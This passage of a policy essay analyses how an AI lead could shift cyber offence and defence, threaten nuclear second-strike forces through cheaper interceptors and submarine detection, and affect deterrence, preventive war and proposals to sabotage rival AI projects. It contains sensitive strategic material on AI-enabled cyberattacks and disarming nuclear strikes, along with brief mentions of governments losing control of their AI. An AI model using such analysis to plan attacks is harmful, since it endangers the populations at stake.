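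The damage was nevertheless small. By October 26 one research group had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers succeeded against a decoy server that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. In November the security firm Dream described an apparently Chinese campaign that had used AI and taken control of 25 servers, some of them in a system with links to the US government.

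Defenders' speed explains only part of this outcome. The attack was unreliable against busy servers with ordinary settings, so many owners who patched late escaped harm. Trail of Bits, another security firm, said it had built a version that worked on standard configurations, but it kept this private. The emergency is good evidence that large hosting companies can install a patch within a day, but it does little to show that the internet could withstand a more reliable attack.

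### Whether AI favours attack or defence

AI is most likely to favour defenders in the long run. A developer can search its own code for flaws before release, while an attacker usually has to wait until the software is in use. One patch protects everyone who installs it. AI can also help rewrite old programs in safer programming languages, which removes whole classes of flaws. If developers remove flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will have fewer left to find. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a permanent advantage, though it expects a dangerous period first, when people find flaws faster than they can patch them. Burdette and colleagues at RAND also recommend favouring cyber resilience.

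Money affects the result too. The British institute found that Mythos did better the more computing it could use, up to the limit of the test. The writer Drew Breunig concluded from this that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on using them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Where software has millions of users, they may be able to afford this by sharing the cost. A town's water company would find it much harder, because it has to secure its own network and might face a foreign government.

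Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official in charge of cyber policy, argues in the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that AI will make cyberattacks much more important. Governments have long described cyber weapons as strategic but have nearly always used them for limited purposes, because they had trouble predicting the effects, their own secrecy rules hindered them, and they could not assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts mattered most, and that AI systems able to pursue goals with some independence will relieve it.

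A government could use a head start in AI to attack other countries' systems rather than repair its own, and AI could let it attack many more of them at once. If, for illustration, a hundred experts can maintain access to 20 foreign networks, a government might disrupt a few ports or power companies in a war. If AI let the same experts manage 400, the government could try to disrupt many parts of a country at once. Jim Mitre of RAND described an extreme version to a Senate subcommittee, in which a country with a sudden lead in AI might be able to launch a "splendid first cyber strike" by finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's defences (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

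AI also eases the shortage of experts for defenders, but probably more slowly than for attackers, because defenders depend on thousands of maintainers and system owners who each work at their own pace, while an attacker can direct its own team. Attackers also need only one way in. If a network has 50 flaws and its owner has an independent 95% chance of repairing each one, the chance that all are repaired is only about 8%.

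More experts would not remove the other obstacles. A government that can break into a power company still may not know how long the power would stay out or how the other side would respond. Chinese hackers got into American power, water and communications systems before models like Mythos existed, so access alone does not produce a strategic effect. The British simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

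Attackers will probably gain more from AI at first, and defenders may gain more later, at least where owners keep their software up to date. A lead of six to nine months is long enough to fix a self-updating browser on most users' computers, but much too short to replace the ageing control systems of power stations and waterworks, which are among the most likely targets of a strategic attack.

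## Whether an AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit how much a country can gain from any other military advantage. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and stronger conventional forces, but it can't make Russia give up anything that Russia would risk a nuclear war to keep. A country with far better AI would face the same limit unless the AI also let it escape nuclear retaliation, as Aschenbrenner expects it would.

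*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Launching a nuclear attack on a country that has it is close to suicide. A *counterforce strike* is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. If it prevented all or nearly all retaliation, the attacker might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, uses that term for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination".

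Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, covers the technology in more detail in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026.

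### What a disarming attack requires

The attacker has to do five things almost at once:

1. Defeat launch on warning, the practice of firing back before the attacker's warheads land. Satellites see missiles take off, and a land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. An attacker can cut the warning to about ten minutes by firing from submarines near the coast on low, flat paths.
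2. Find and destroy the submarines at sea. Each may carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads apiece.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles. Russia and China have them, and the United States doesn't.
4. Destroy the silos. Their positions are known, but it takes almost a direct hit to destroy one. A 2006 study by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads for Russia's 799 fixed targets, which included airfields and bases.
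5. Intercept whatever the rival still manages to launch.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime, when most mobile launchers would be parked in their garrisons and only a handful of submarines would be at sea. The attacker would have to find those few submarines and hit everything else before it could launch. This depends on the rival noticing nothing while several branches of the attacker's armed forces prepare for months. Pimpale calls coordination among those branches by far the biggest uncertainty in defeating launch on warning. A rival that became suspicious could send out its mobile launchers and submarines within days, and the attacker would then have to find those too.

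Leaders must also be willing to order the attack, and Pimpale expects better guidance to make that decision easier by allowing smaller warheads. A warhead that lands within 10 to 15 metres of a silo needs a yield of only 0.3 kilotons to destroy it, about a fiftieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He estimates that an attack with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The total would be that low only if the attacker faced almost no retaliation.

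### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale mainly argues that cost has protected nuclear deterrence more than physics has. Known technology could provide most of what a country needs to undo deterrence, but nobody could afford enough of it. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country could build satellites, drones and interceptors cheaply while its rival still paid the old prices.

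He measures this with the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10. A country defending itself this way will run out of money before its rival does. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and building missiles becomes the losing strategy.

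A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. The table shows how much the leader would have to spend for each dollar its rival spent on $1 million missiles.

| Price of an interceptor | One interceptor per missile | Four interceptors per missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $40 |
| $1 million (tenfold cut) | $1 | $4 |
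| $100,000 (hundredfold cut) | $0.10 | $0.40 |

A tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors would, at best, make stopping a missile as cheap as building one. That would still be a large change, because a much richer country can afford to match its rival's spending. But this assumes one interceptor per missile, which is optimistic because many missiles carry several warheads as well as decoys, and interceptors miss. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at a warhead gives a 96% chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴), if the misses are independent. At that rate, the whole stock would be used up on 11 warheads, and a single surviving submarine could fire 80 or more.

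The leader would need 900 such interceptors, nine per warhead, to have a better than 90% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could help cut the price of an interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, reducing the total from $63 billion to $2.7 billion. But each interceptor also needs a silo costing about $21 million, and he doesn't expect AI to make silos much cheaper, because most of their cost is manual labour and materials. With silos included, the total would fall from $82 billion to $22 billion, a less than fourfold reduction. He suggests keeping several interceptors together to spread the cost. Part of the saving has little to do with AI, because he thinks a company like SpaceX could build the same interceptor today for a quarter of the price.

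Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The United States is already pursuing this in its Golden Dome programme. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors might cost about $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. The launch estimate is based on a price of $100 a kilogram. At the present price of about $1,600, launching them would cost $160 billion.

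Orbital interceptors have a worse problem because, by Pimpale's own numbers, they can cost far more than the missiles they stop. Most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, so he assumes it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile, and another 10,000 for each further missile launched from the same place at about the same time. At the prices he hopes for, 10,000 interceptors cost $2 billion. Even if each of the rival's missiles cost $100 million, the leader would have to spend $20 for every dollar the rival spent. The rival could exploit this by putting more missiles in one submarine or missile field. Orbital interceptors make more sense against scattered trucks with one missile each, but Pimpale thinks a submarine is the most likely survivor.

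Winter-Levy is much less hopeful about missile defence. He puts the cost of a system under discussion in Washington at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale's $20 billion estimate is narrower in scope, as it covers building and launching one set of interceptors but not ground-based defences or decades of upkeep.

### Whether AI can make weapons ten times cheaper

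Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work take 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% goes on producing and launching rockets. If AI made all the research and overheads free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, production, including welding, assembly and raw materials, would also have to become 68–80% cheaper.

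Pimpale answers that the parts these companies buy also involve a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for testing and for design work spread over a small number of sales. This is a good reason to think that savings could pass down the supply chain, but mass production would also save much of this money without AI. Once a country orders 100,000 interceptors, the design cost of each is tiny, and most of the remaining cost is factory work. Pimpale accepts that much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is unwritten and may be hard to automate. He calls this the largest technical uncertainty in both missile defence and submarine detection.

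He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That could be roughly true of Russia, which has no significant AI industry and, he thinks, would probably depend on open models several years old, but it fits China poorly. Suppose AI makes weapons ten times cheaper over ten years, at a steady rate, and China's models are nine months behind. China would then pay about 19% more than the United States for the same weapon at the same time. If the tenfold drop took only two years, China would pay about 2.4 times as much. It would pay ten times as much only if its lag were as long as the entire period in which costs fell.

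Pimpale acknowledges that the lead would have to be longer than the seven months he estimates the United States has now. He expects one country to pull away eventually, as AI speeds up AI research and companies get better at keeping secrets. His argument therefore depends on cheap engineering and a lead much longer than any of the 2026 estimates.

### Finding submarines

Submarines matter most because even one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. Winter-Levy says a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has five boats at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is 77%.

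The search for submarines may cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other radio waves, so navies mostly listen for them. Only low-pitched sound travels far, and changes in the water distort it along the way. The sea is also getting noisier as shipping increases, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that physics limits even a cleverer listener, because usable sound still has to reach the microphone.

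Pimpale agrees that better listening probably wouldn't be enough, so he proposes combining it with other methods. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites might detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, even if it stays still. Underwater drones could then follow it. But lasers can't penetrate cloud, which often covers the waters where Russian and Chinese submarines patrol, and neither kind of satellite can detect submarines under sea ice. A submarine can also weaken its wake by going slower and deeper.

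By a rough estimate, covering ten million square miles of ocean would take about 230,000 magnetic detectors like the one China developed in 2017, which could find a submarine from 6 kilometres away. Extending the range is hard because a submarine's magnetic field fades with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes eight times the sensitivity. Ships that send out sound and listen for echoes can detect a submarine at perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres, so roughly 800 to 3,300 of them could cover the same area, though each would give away its own position. No navy has a fleet like that, but it is physically possible, and cheap uncrewed vessels would make it more feasible.

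The difficulty of finding submarines also depends on whose they are. American submarines spread out across the deep ocean, while Russian and Chinese ones usually stay near home, where their own navies can protect them. An American attacker would have less water to search but would have to search among hostile ships and aircraft.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, at first with underwater microphones in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". So the ocean does not automatically protect submarines, and a country can fall behind at hiding them for years. But Soviet submarines were noisy and, unlike American ones, had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks that even then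 the United States could never have carried out a disarming strike.

A rival would also interfere with the search. It could jam sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers so that the attacker heard dozens of boats. Both sides of the debate cite a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who concluded that submarines should remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years and would gain more from new technology than the forces hunting them. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead. If the two sides are only months apart, Stefanick's conclusion is the better guide.

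### Mobile launchers and command systems

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines, and AI is well suited to the search. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software. The software only has to narrow each truck's location to an area small enough for the attacker to destroy with nuclear warheads.

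The countermeasures are cheap at first. Lalwani mentions dummy launchers and nets over roads, and Winter-Levy adds that driving faster makes the attacker's task harder. In a crisis, the rival could also shoot down satellites. Pimpale concedes that tunnels of metal mesh and opaque fabric would defeat radar and cameras, and that a country could put them up in weeks or months. The attacker might then build satellites that detect exhaust fumes from the tunnels, and the rival could seal and ventilate them or switch to electric trucks. By then, the launchers would have lost much of their original advantage of hiding cheaply on ordinary roads. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, one of the researchers behind the "fog of war machine", thinks automated deception could help preserve nuclear deterrence.

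An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons themselves aren't on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. An intruder who needs to stay inside such a system for months also risks being discovered, and the intrusion could look like the start of a war.

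Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically, whereas Pimpale thinks it passed the decision to officers in a bunker. Either way, an attacker would only gain time, which might be enough to destroy silos and parked trucks but not submarines it hadn't found.

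Nobody can rehearse any of this against the real target. A country can test an interceptor on a dummy missile, but it can't practise sinking every Chinese submarine, and software that has worked only on a model of China's command system may fail on the real one. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A careful president would want to know how often the system had been right before, but there would be no track record for the whole operation.

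### How quickly each side could act

Pimpale's date of the mid-2030s combines forecasts about AI and construction. For AI, he started from models that could reliably do software tasks of about an hour in 2026, and expected tasks of several days in the early 2030s. The AI forecast already looks too slow, because by the end of 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

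Construction is less likely to speed up as much. Pimpale estimates two to four years for the system that finds submarines and three to five for missile defence, even with AI doing much of the design. He puts the whole effort at two to five years once a country has a large enough lead, which gives the rival time to respond. If the leader takes five years and the rival's AI is nine months behind, the rival will match the AI the leader started with after nine months and have more than four years left to use it. The rival could also see much of the build-up, because a country can't hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

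The leader's best chance of surprise would therefore come from software. Winter-Levy points out that if AI suddenly let a country make much better use of the intelligence it already collected, other countries might not notice. The improvement could expose mobile launchers, and perhaps some submarines, without any new factories, but it would not provide interceptors for the missiles that survived.

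A country that discovered a weakness in its nuclear forces might need many years to replace them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, raises the concern that AI will find such weaknesses faster than the United States can fix them. It notes that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and that the next American missile submarine, the Columbia class, is meant to serve until late in this century.

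The Navy plans to replace 14 older boats with 12 Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). It bought the first in fiscal year 2021 and the second in 2024. It intended to buy the other ten, one a year, from 2026 to 2035, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Report to Congress on Navy's Columbia-class Submarine Program* (2025). In July 2026 it ordered five of them and nine attack submarines for $76.6 billion, according to Ceder's *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (2026).

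In 2024 the Navy expected the first boat to be 12 to 16 months late, arriving between October 2028 and February 2029, according to *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024) by Congress's auditors, the GAO. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the pace of shipyard work had more than doubled and delivery in 2028 was again likely. That is still seven years after the purchase. If the last boat took as long, it would arrive in about 2042, well after Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become realistic. He estimates that even with very advanced AI, a new design would take at least five to seven years.

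If a rival learned to detect something basic about these submarines, such as their wake, the United States couldn't replace the fleet in time. But it could change where and how deep they sail, and use decoys and jamming, much sooner. The slow replacement schedule is therefore most dangerous if these measures can't hide the weakness. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing several different ways to retaliate so that no single discovery defeats them all, but admit that this could start an arms race.

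### Whether success would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to very advanced AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If AI improves in many small steps, an army with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. People who favour a race often assume instead that there is a threshold, and that whoever crosses it first can dominate everyone below it. The small-steps view fits the cost calculation above, in which a rival's lag of a few months gives only a modest advantage.

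They also doubt that a leader could get 15 levels ahead. Extra computing power may bring smaller and smaller improvements, while a follower can copy or steal the leader's work. People generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-point scale, where five would keep out the most capable governments. A frightened rival might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

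A runaway acceleration in AI research could overcome these obstacles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, and a government that doesn't control its AI has no advantage to use. This makes a decisive advantage seem less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a government might keep control through luck or good engineering. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also take the possibility of such an acceleration seriously. They expect testing, new doctrine and political caution to slow a government down even after a sudden breakthrough, but Lalwani says the breakthrough could "really change the calculus" for nuclear deterrence.

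Disarming one rival would not be enough for world domination. Pimpale's definition requires knocking out all other states' nuclear arsenals, yet he mostly leaves Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea out of his analysis to save space. A country that feared being disarmed could also threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil in the hope of causing a nuclear winter, as Goldstein and Salib describe. Such a threat would be reckless and hard to believe, but interceptors could not stop the retaliation because it would not depend on missiles.

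A country that led in AI could still gain a great deal even if nuclear deterrence held. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to risk a nuclear war. In such conflicts, the side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it would lose much of its ability to use force around the world but could still defend its own territory.

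### Physics, cost and time

The dispute over physics is mainly about how far away a quiet submarine can be detected, and whether an interceptor can tell a warhead from a decoy in space. Governments keep the best data secret. On the public evidence, the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Pimpale doesn't expect better listening to find the submarines either.

They disagree much more about cost. Pimpale expects the cost of sensors and interceptors to fall faster than that of missiles, nets and decoys. His own figures don't support this for orbital interceptors, and rocket companies' accounts are better evidence for a twofold or threefold saving than for a tenfold one.

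Time matters most, because nearly every countermeasure works if the rival has a few years to prepare, while a leader with a big enough head start could pay for many inefficient interceptors. The United States could not expect to disarm China with a lead of six to nine months, because construction would take two to five years. A lead of many years, or a sudden advance that China didn't notice, would make Pimpale's scenario much more plausible.

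Even if all of these disagreements were settled, one would remain, over how useful it is to destroy most of a rival's weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90% is of little use, because the other 10% would still do catastrophic damage. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the difference is worth preparing for. AI might let a government reduce its losses from twenty cities to two long before it could reduce them to zero, and whether any leader would then be willing to attack is a political question.

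## Whether a lead deters rivals or provokes them

An American lead of six to nine months would not disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but it could affect whether that rival starts a smaller war. The rival might hold back because an attack looked likely to fail, or it might attack sooner because it feared that the lead would grow.

### What a deterrent needs

To deter an attack, a country needs the capability to defeat or punish it, the will to do so, and a rival that knows about both. Suppose the rival expects to win with probability p, would gain V by winning, and would lose C whether or not it won. Attacking makes sense to it only if pV > C. The capability to defeat an attack, known as denial, lowers p, while the threat of punishment raises C. The rival acts on its own estimates of p, V and C, so a defence it doesn't know about won't deter it.

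AI mainly adds capability. It does little for will, which depends on what a government thinks is at stake, and it makes capability harder for rivals to see. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how good a drone's software is. Foreign intelligence services may see no sign of a breakthrough inside a data centre. Laird (2026) warns in *AI and International Security*, a summary of an OpenAI paper on the subject, that the first sign of such a breakthrough could be its use.

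A government that wants its AI to deter anyone therefore has to reveal something. A nuclear test proves that the bomb works and doesn't help anyone stop it. But if the United States proved its capability by describing the software flaw it would use to shut down a Chinese port, China would repair the flaw. Similarly, an opponent that learns how a targeting system recognises ships can design decoys to fool it. Strategists call this the "conceal or reveal" problem, because the disclosure needed for deterrence may stop the capability from working.

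Better AI could make it easier for a country to reveal its cyber capabilities, because it could replace what it loses sooner. Suppose a country has secret ways into a rival's networks, and the rival finds and closes five of them whenever the country demonstrates one. Replacing those five would take five months if experts need a month for each, but only five days if a model can find a new one every day. A country can also advertise a general ability without giving away details, as Anthropic did when it announced what Mythos Preview could do but kept unrepaired flaws secret. This is less convincing than a demonstration, because being good at finding flaws doesn't prove that a country can get into a particular port.

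Threats can also be deliberately vague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat works, because rivals may have had no reason to try outside a war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, quote a historian's remark that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", which always makes it hard to prove.

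### Denial in the Taiwan Strait

China claims Taiwan, and an invasion fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water in the Taiwan Strait. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" with classified weapons. Under his plan, drones would hold up the invasion for a month while other forces arrived.

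AI could help such a plan by guiding drones through jamming. Suppose, for illustration, that China sends 150 landing ships and needs 100 to get across. The defenders have 400 drones in range, and two hits disable a ship. If 15% of the drones hit, they disable 30 ships and the invasion succeeds, but if half hit, they disable 100 and it fails. The invasion fails at any hit rate above 25%. This assumes that the drones spread evenly over the fleet and survive China's first strikes on their launch sites.

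Whether the drones also prevent the invasion depends on what China's leaders know and when. Suppose the drones would cut China's chance of success from 60% to 30%, and its leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 and the losses from any attempt at 40. They will attack if they think their chance of success is above 40%.

| Situation | China's estimate of its chance | Real chance | China's best choice, as it sees it |
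|---|---|---|---|
| The drones are in place but secret | 60% | 30% | Attack |
| The drones are in place and China knows | 30% | 30% | Hold back |
| China knows and has found a partial countermeasure | 50% | 50% | Attack |
| The drones will arrive in two years and China knows | 60% now, 30% later | 60% now, 30% later | Attack now |

If the drones stay secret, the defence works but deterrence fails, and China goes to war when it would have held back had it known about them. Revealing them prevents war until China finds a countermeasure. The worst policy is to announce them long before they are in place. On these numbers, the United States should deploy the drones secretly and then reveal them.

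A temporary advantage also gives China a reason to wait. If China expects its own AI to be good enough to defeat the drones in six months, it can postpone the invasion, so the United States would have to keep improving the drones. China could also impose a blockade instead of invading. Its coast guard would turn merchant ships away, and drones built to sink landing ships would be of little use unless the defenders were willing to fire first.

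### Why a growing lead can provoke a war

If China knows the drones are coming, it has a reason to attack early, even though they are purely defensive. This is an extreme case of the *security dilemma*, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind and nobody ends up safer. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), notes that the dilemma is worst when rivals cannot distinguish defensive capabilities from offensive ones. The NSA's interest in Mythos for both defence and attack shows that AI fits this description well.

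In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control won't work for AI because inspectors would have to look into military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware, so that rivals could tell it apart from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. But such marks reassure a rival only if nobody can copy the same software onto unmarked machines.

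The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. War is wasteful, so two governments that know who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell showed why they may still fail to reach one. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. This *commitment problem* can cause a war even if neither side misunderstands anything.

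In a simplified version of their argument, let W₁ be what the weakening country can expect from fighting this year, and W₂ what it can expect from next year onwards if it waits. Let b be the most that the rising country can give it this year to keep the peace. The weakening country fights now if

W₁ > b + W₂.

Suppose two countries share benefits worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fought, the winner would take all the benefits from then on, and the weakening country would lose 1 from the fighting whether or not it won. It has a 50% chance of winning this year, so its expected payoff from war is W₁ = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The most it can receive this year is the full year's benefits, so b = 1.

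| | Abrupt lead | Gradual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning next year | 10% | 46% |
| W₂ | 0 | 0.46 × 9 − 1 = 3.14 |
| Most that peace can offer (b + W₂) | 1 | 4.14 |
| Decision | Fight, since 4 > 1 | Keep the peace, since 4 < 4.14 |

With the abrupt lead, W₂ is zero because the weaker country would lose more by fighting next year than it could gain, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered. With the gradual lead, its chance of winning also falls to 10%, but over ten years. The rising country can compensate the weaker country for each year's small decline as it happens, starting with 86% of the first year's benefits.

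Laird reports that the OpenAI paper draws the same contrast for AI. If AI's benefits come gradually, the trailing country loses more by attacking than by staying behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it has to choose between attacking soon and accepting permanent inferiority.

Analysts disagree about whether a lead is more likely to develop gradually or suddenly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a long series of small steps that arrive at different times in different fields, with years of manufacturing and testing before many of them matter. Hendrycks and Khoja, like Aschenbrenner, think automated AI research could suddenly put one country far ahead. The estimates from 2026 fit Mazarr's view better, but they measure public models, so they would not reveal a secret breakthrough.

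Gradual change can also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how capable the rival's AI is. Fearon and Powell's argument doesn't address this concern, because it assumes that both sides know the balance of power. Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in another chapter that speed is dangerous too, because it encourages competitors to neglect safety. Kreps's remedy also requires the race to be open as well as fast, but racing countries tend to become more secretive.

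### How afraid a rival would have to be

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a rival that is unsure what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. The rival loses c if it fights now, and V if it waits and the United States later destroys it as an independent state. It should therefore wait if the probability of that outcome is no higher than c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, the limit is 20%.

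For the United States to crush the rival, a decisive advantage has to be possible, and the United States has to get it and choose to use it this way. If the rival puts each of these three conditions at 50%, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined probability is 12.5% and the rival waits, but at 80% each it is 51% and the rival attacks.

Patell and Guest assume in their model that a preventive war would be certain to stop the American project, which overstates the case for attacking. If the war had only a 50% chance of success and the danger stayed the same after a failure, the limit would double to 40%. If the war was likely to turn nuclear, c would be nearly as large as V, and attacking would almost never make sense. A nuclear-armed country facing a lead of a few months would be much better off waiting.

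The American atomic bomb of 1945 offers some historical support. It was an abrupt lead, and Soviet spies had reported on the project while it was under way. But the Soviet Union was then fighting Germany as America's ally and had no means of attacking the laboratories. It built its own bomb instead. So an abrupt lead provokes a preventive war only if the rival can act in time. But leaders can misjudge both the danger and their chances. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

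### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

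According to the summary in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals have a reason to interfere when a country builds superintelligence, because it endangers them if the country keeps control of it and endangers everyone if the country loses control. They could start by secretly sabotaging a model's training, then move on to cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres and power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most companies have lax security. The clearest trigger for interference would be many AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

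MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project before it produces a dangerous system, rather than on retaliating afterwards as a nuclear deterrent does. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. But the saboteur needs access to the rival's computers, which brings back the conceal or reveal problem, because showing that access would help the rival close it.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop. A country that gives up its project ends up in much the same position as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and a country thinks it has a 30% chance of finishing before anyone stops it. Racing then has an expected value of 30, minus whatever the country spends, and stopping is worth nothing.

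Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose research methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is less convincing as a defence of deterrence, because on their account the threat may fail and the rivals may have to carry it out.

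Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. He expects each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides constantly ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. They are right that governments would consider sabotage anyway, but announcing it as a doctrine could make it more likely, especially if the inspections never happened.

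MAIM also conflicts with the effort to protect American models from theft. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. But the guards, access controls and secure hardware that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs, so a government that left its data centres open to sabotage might lose its lead through theft.

### Surviving an attack

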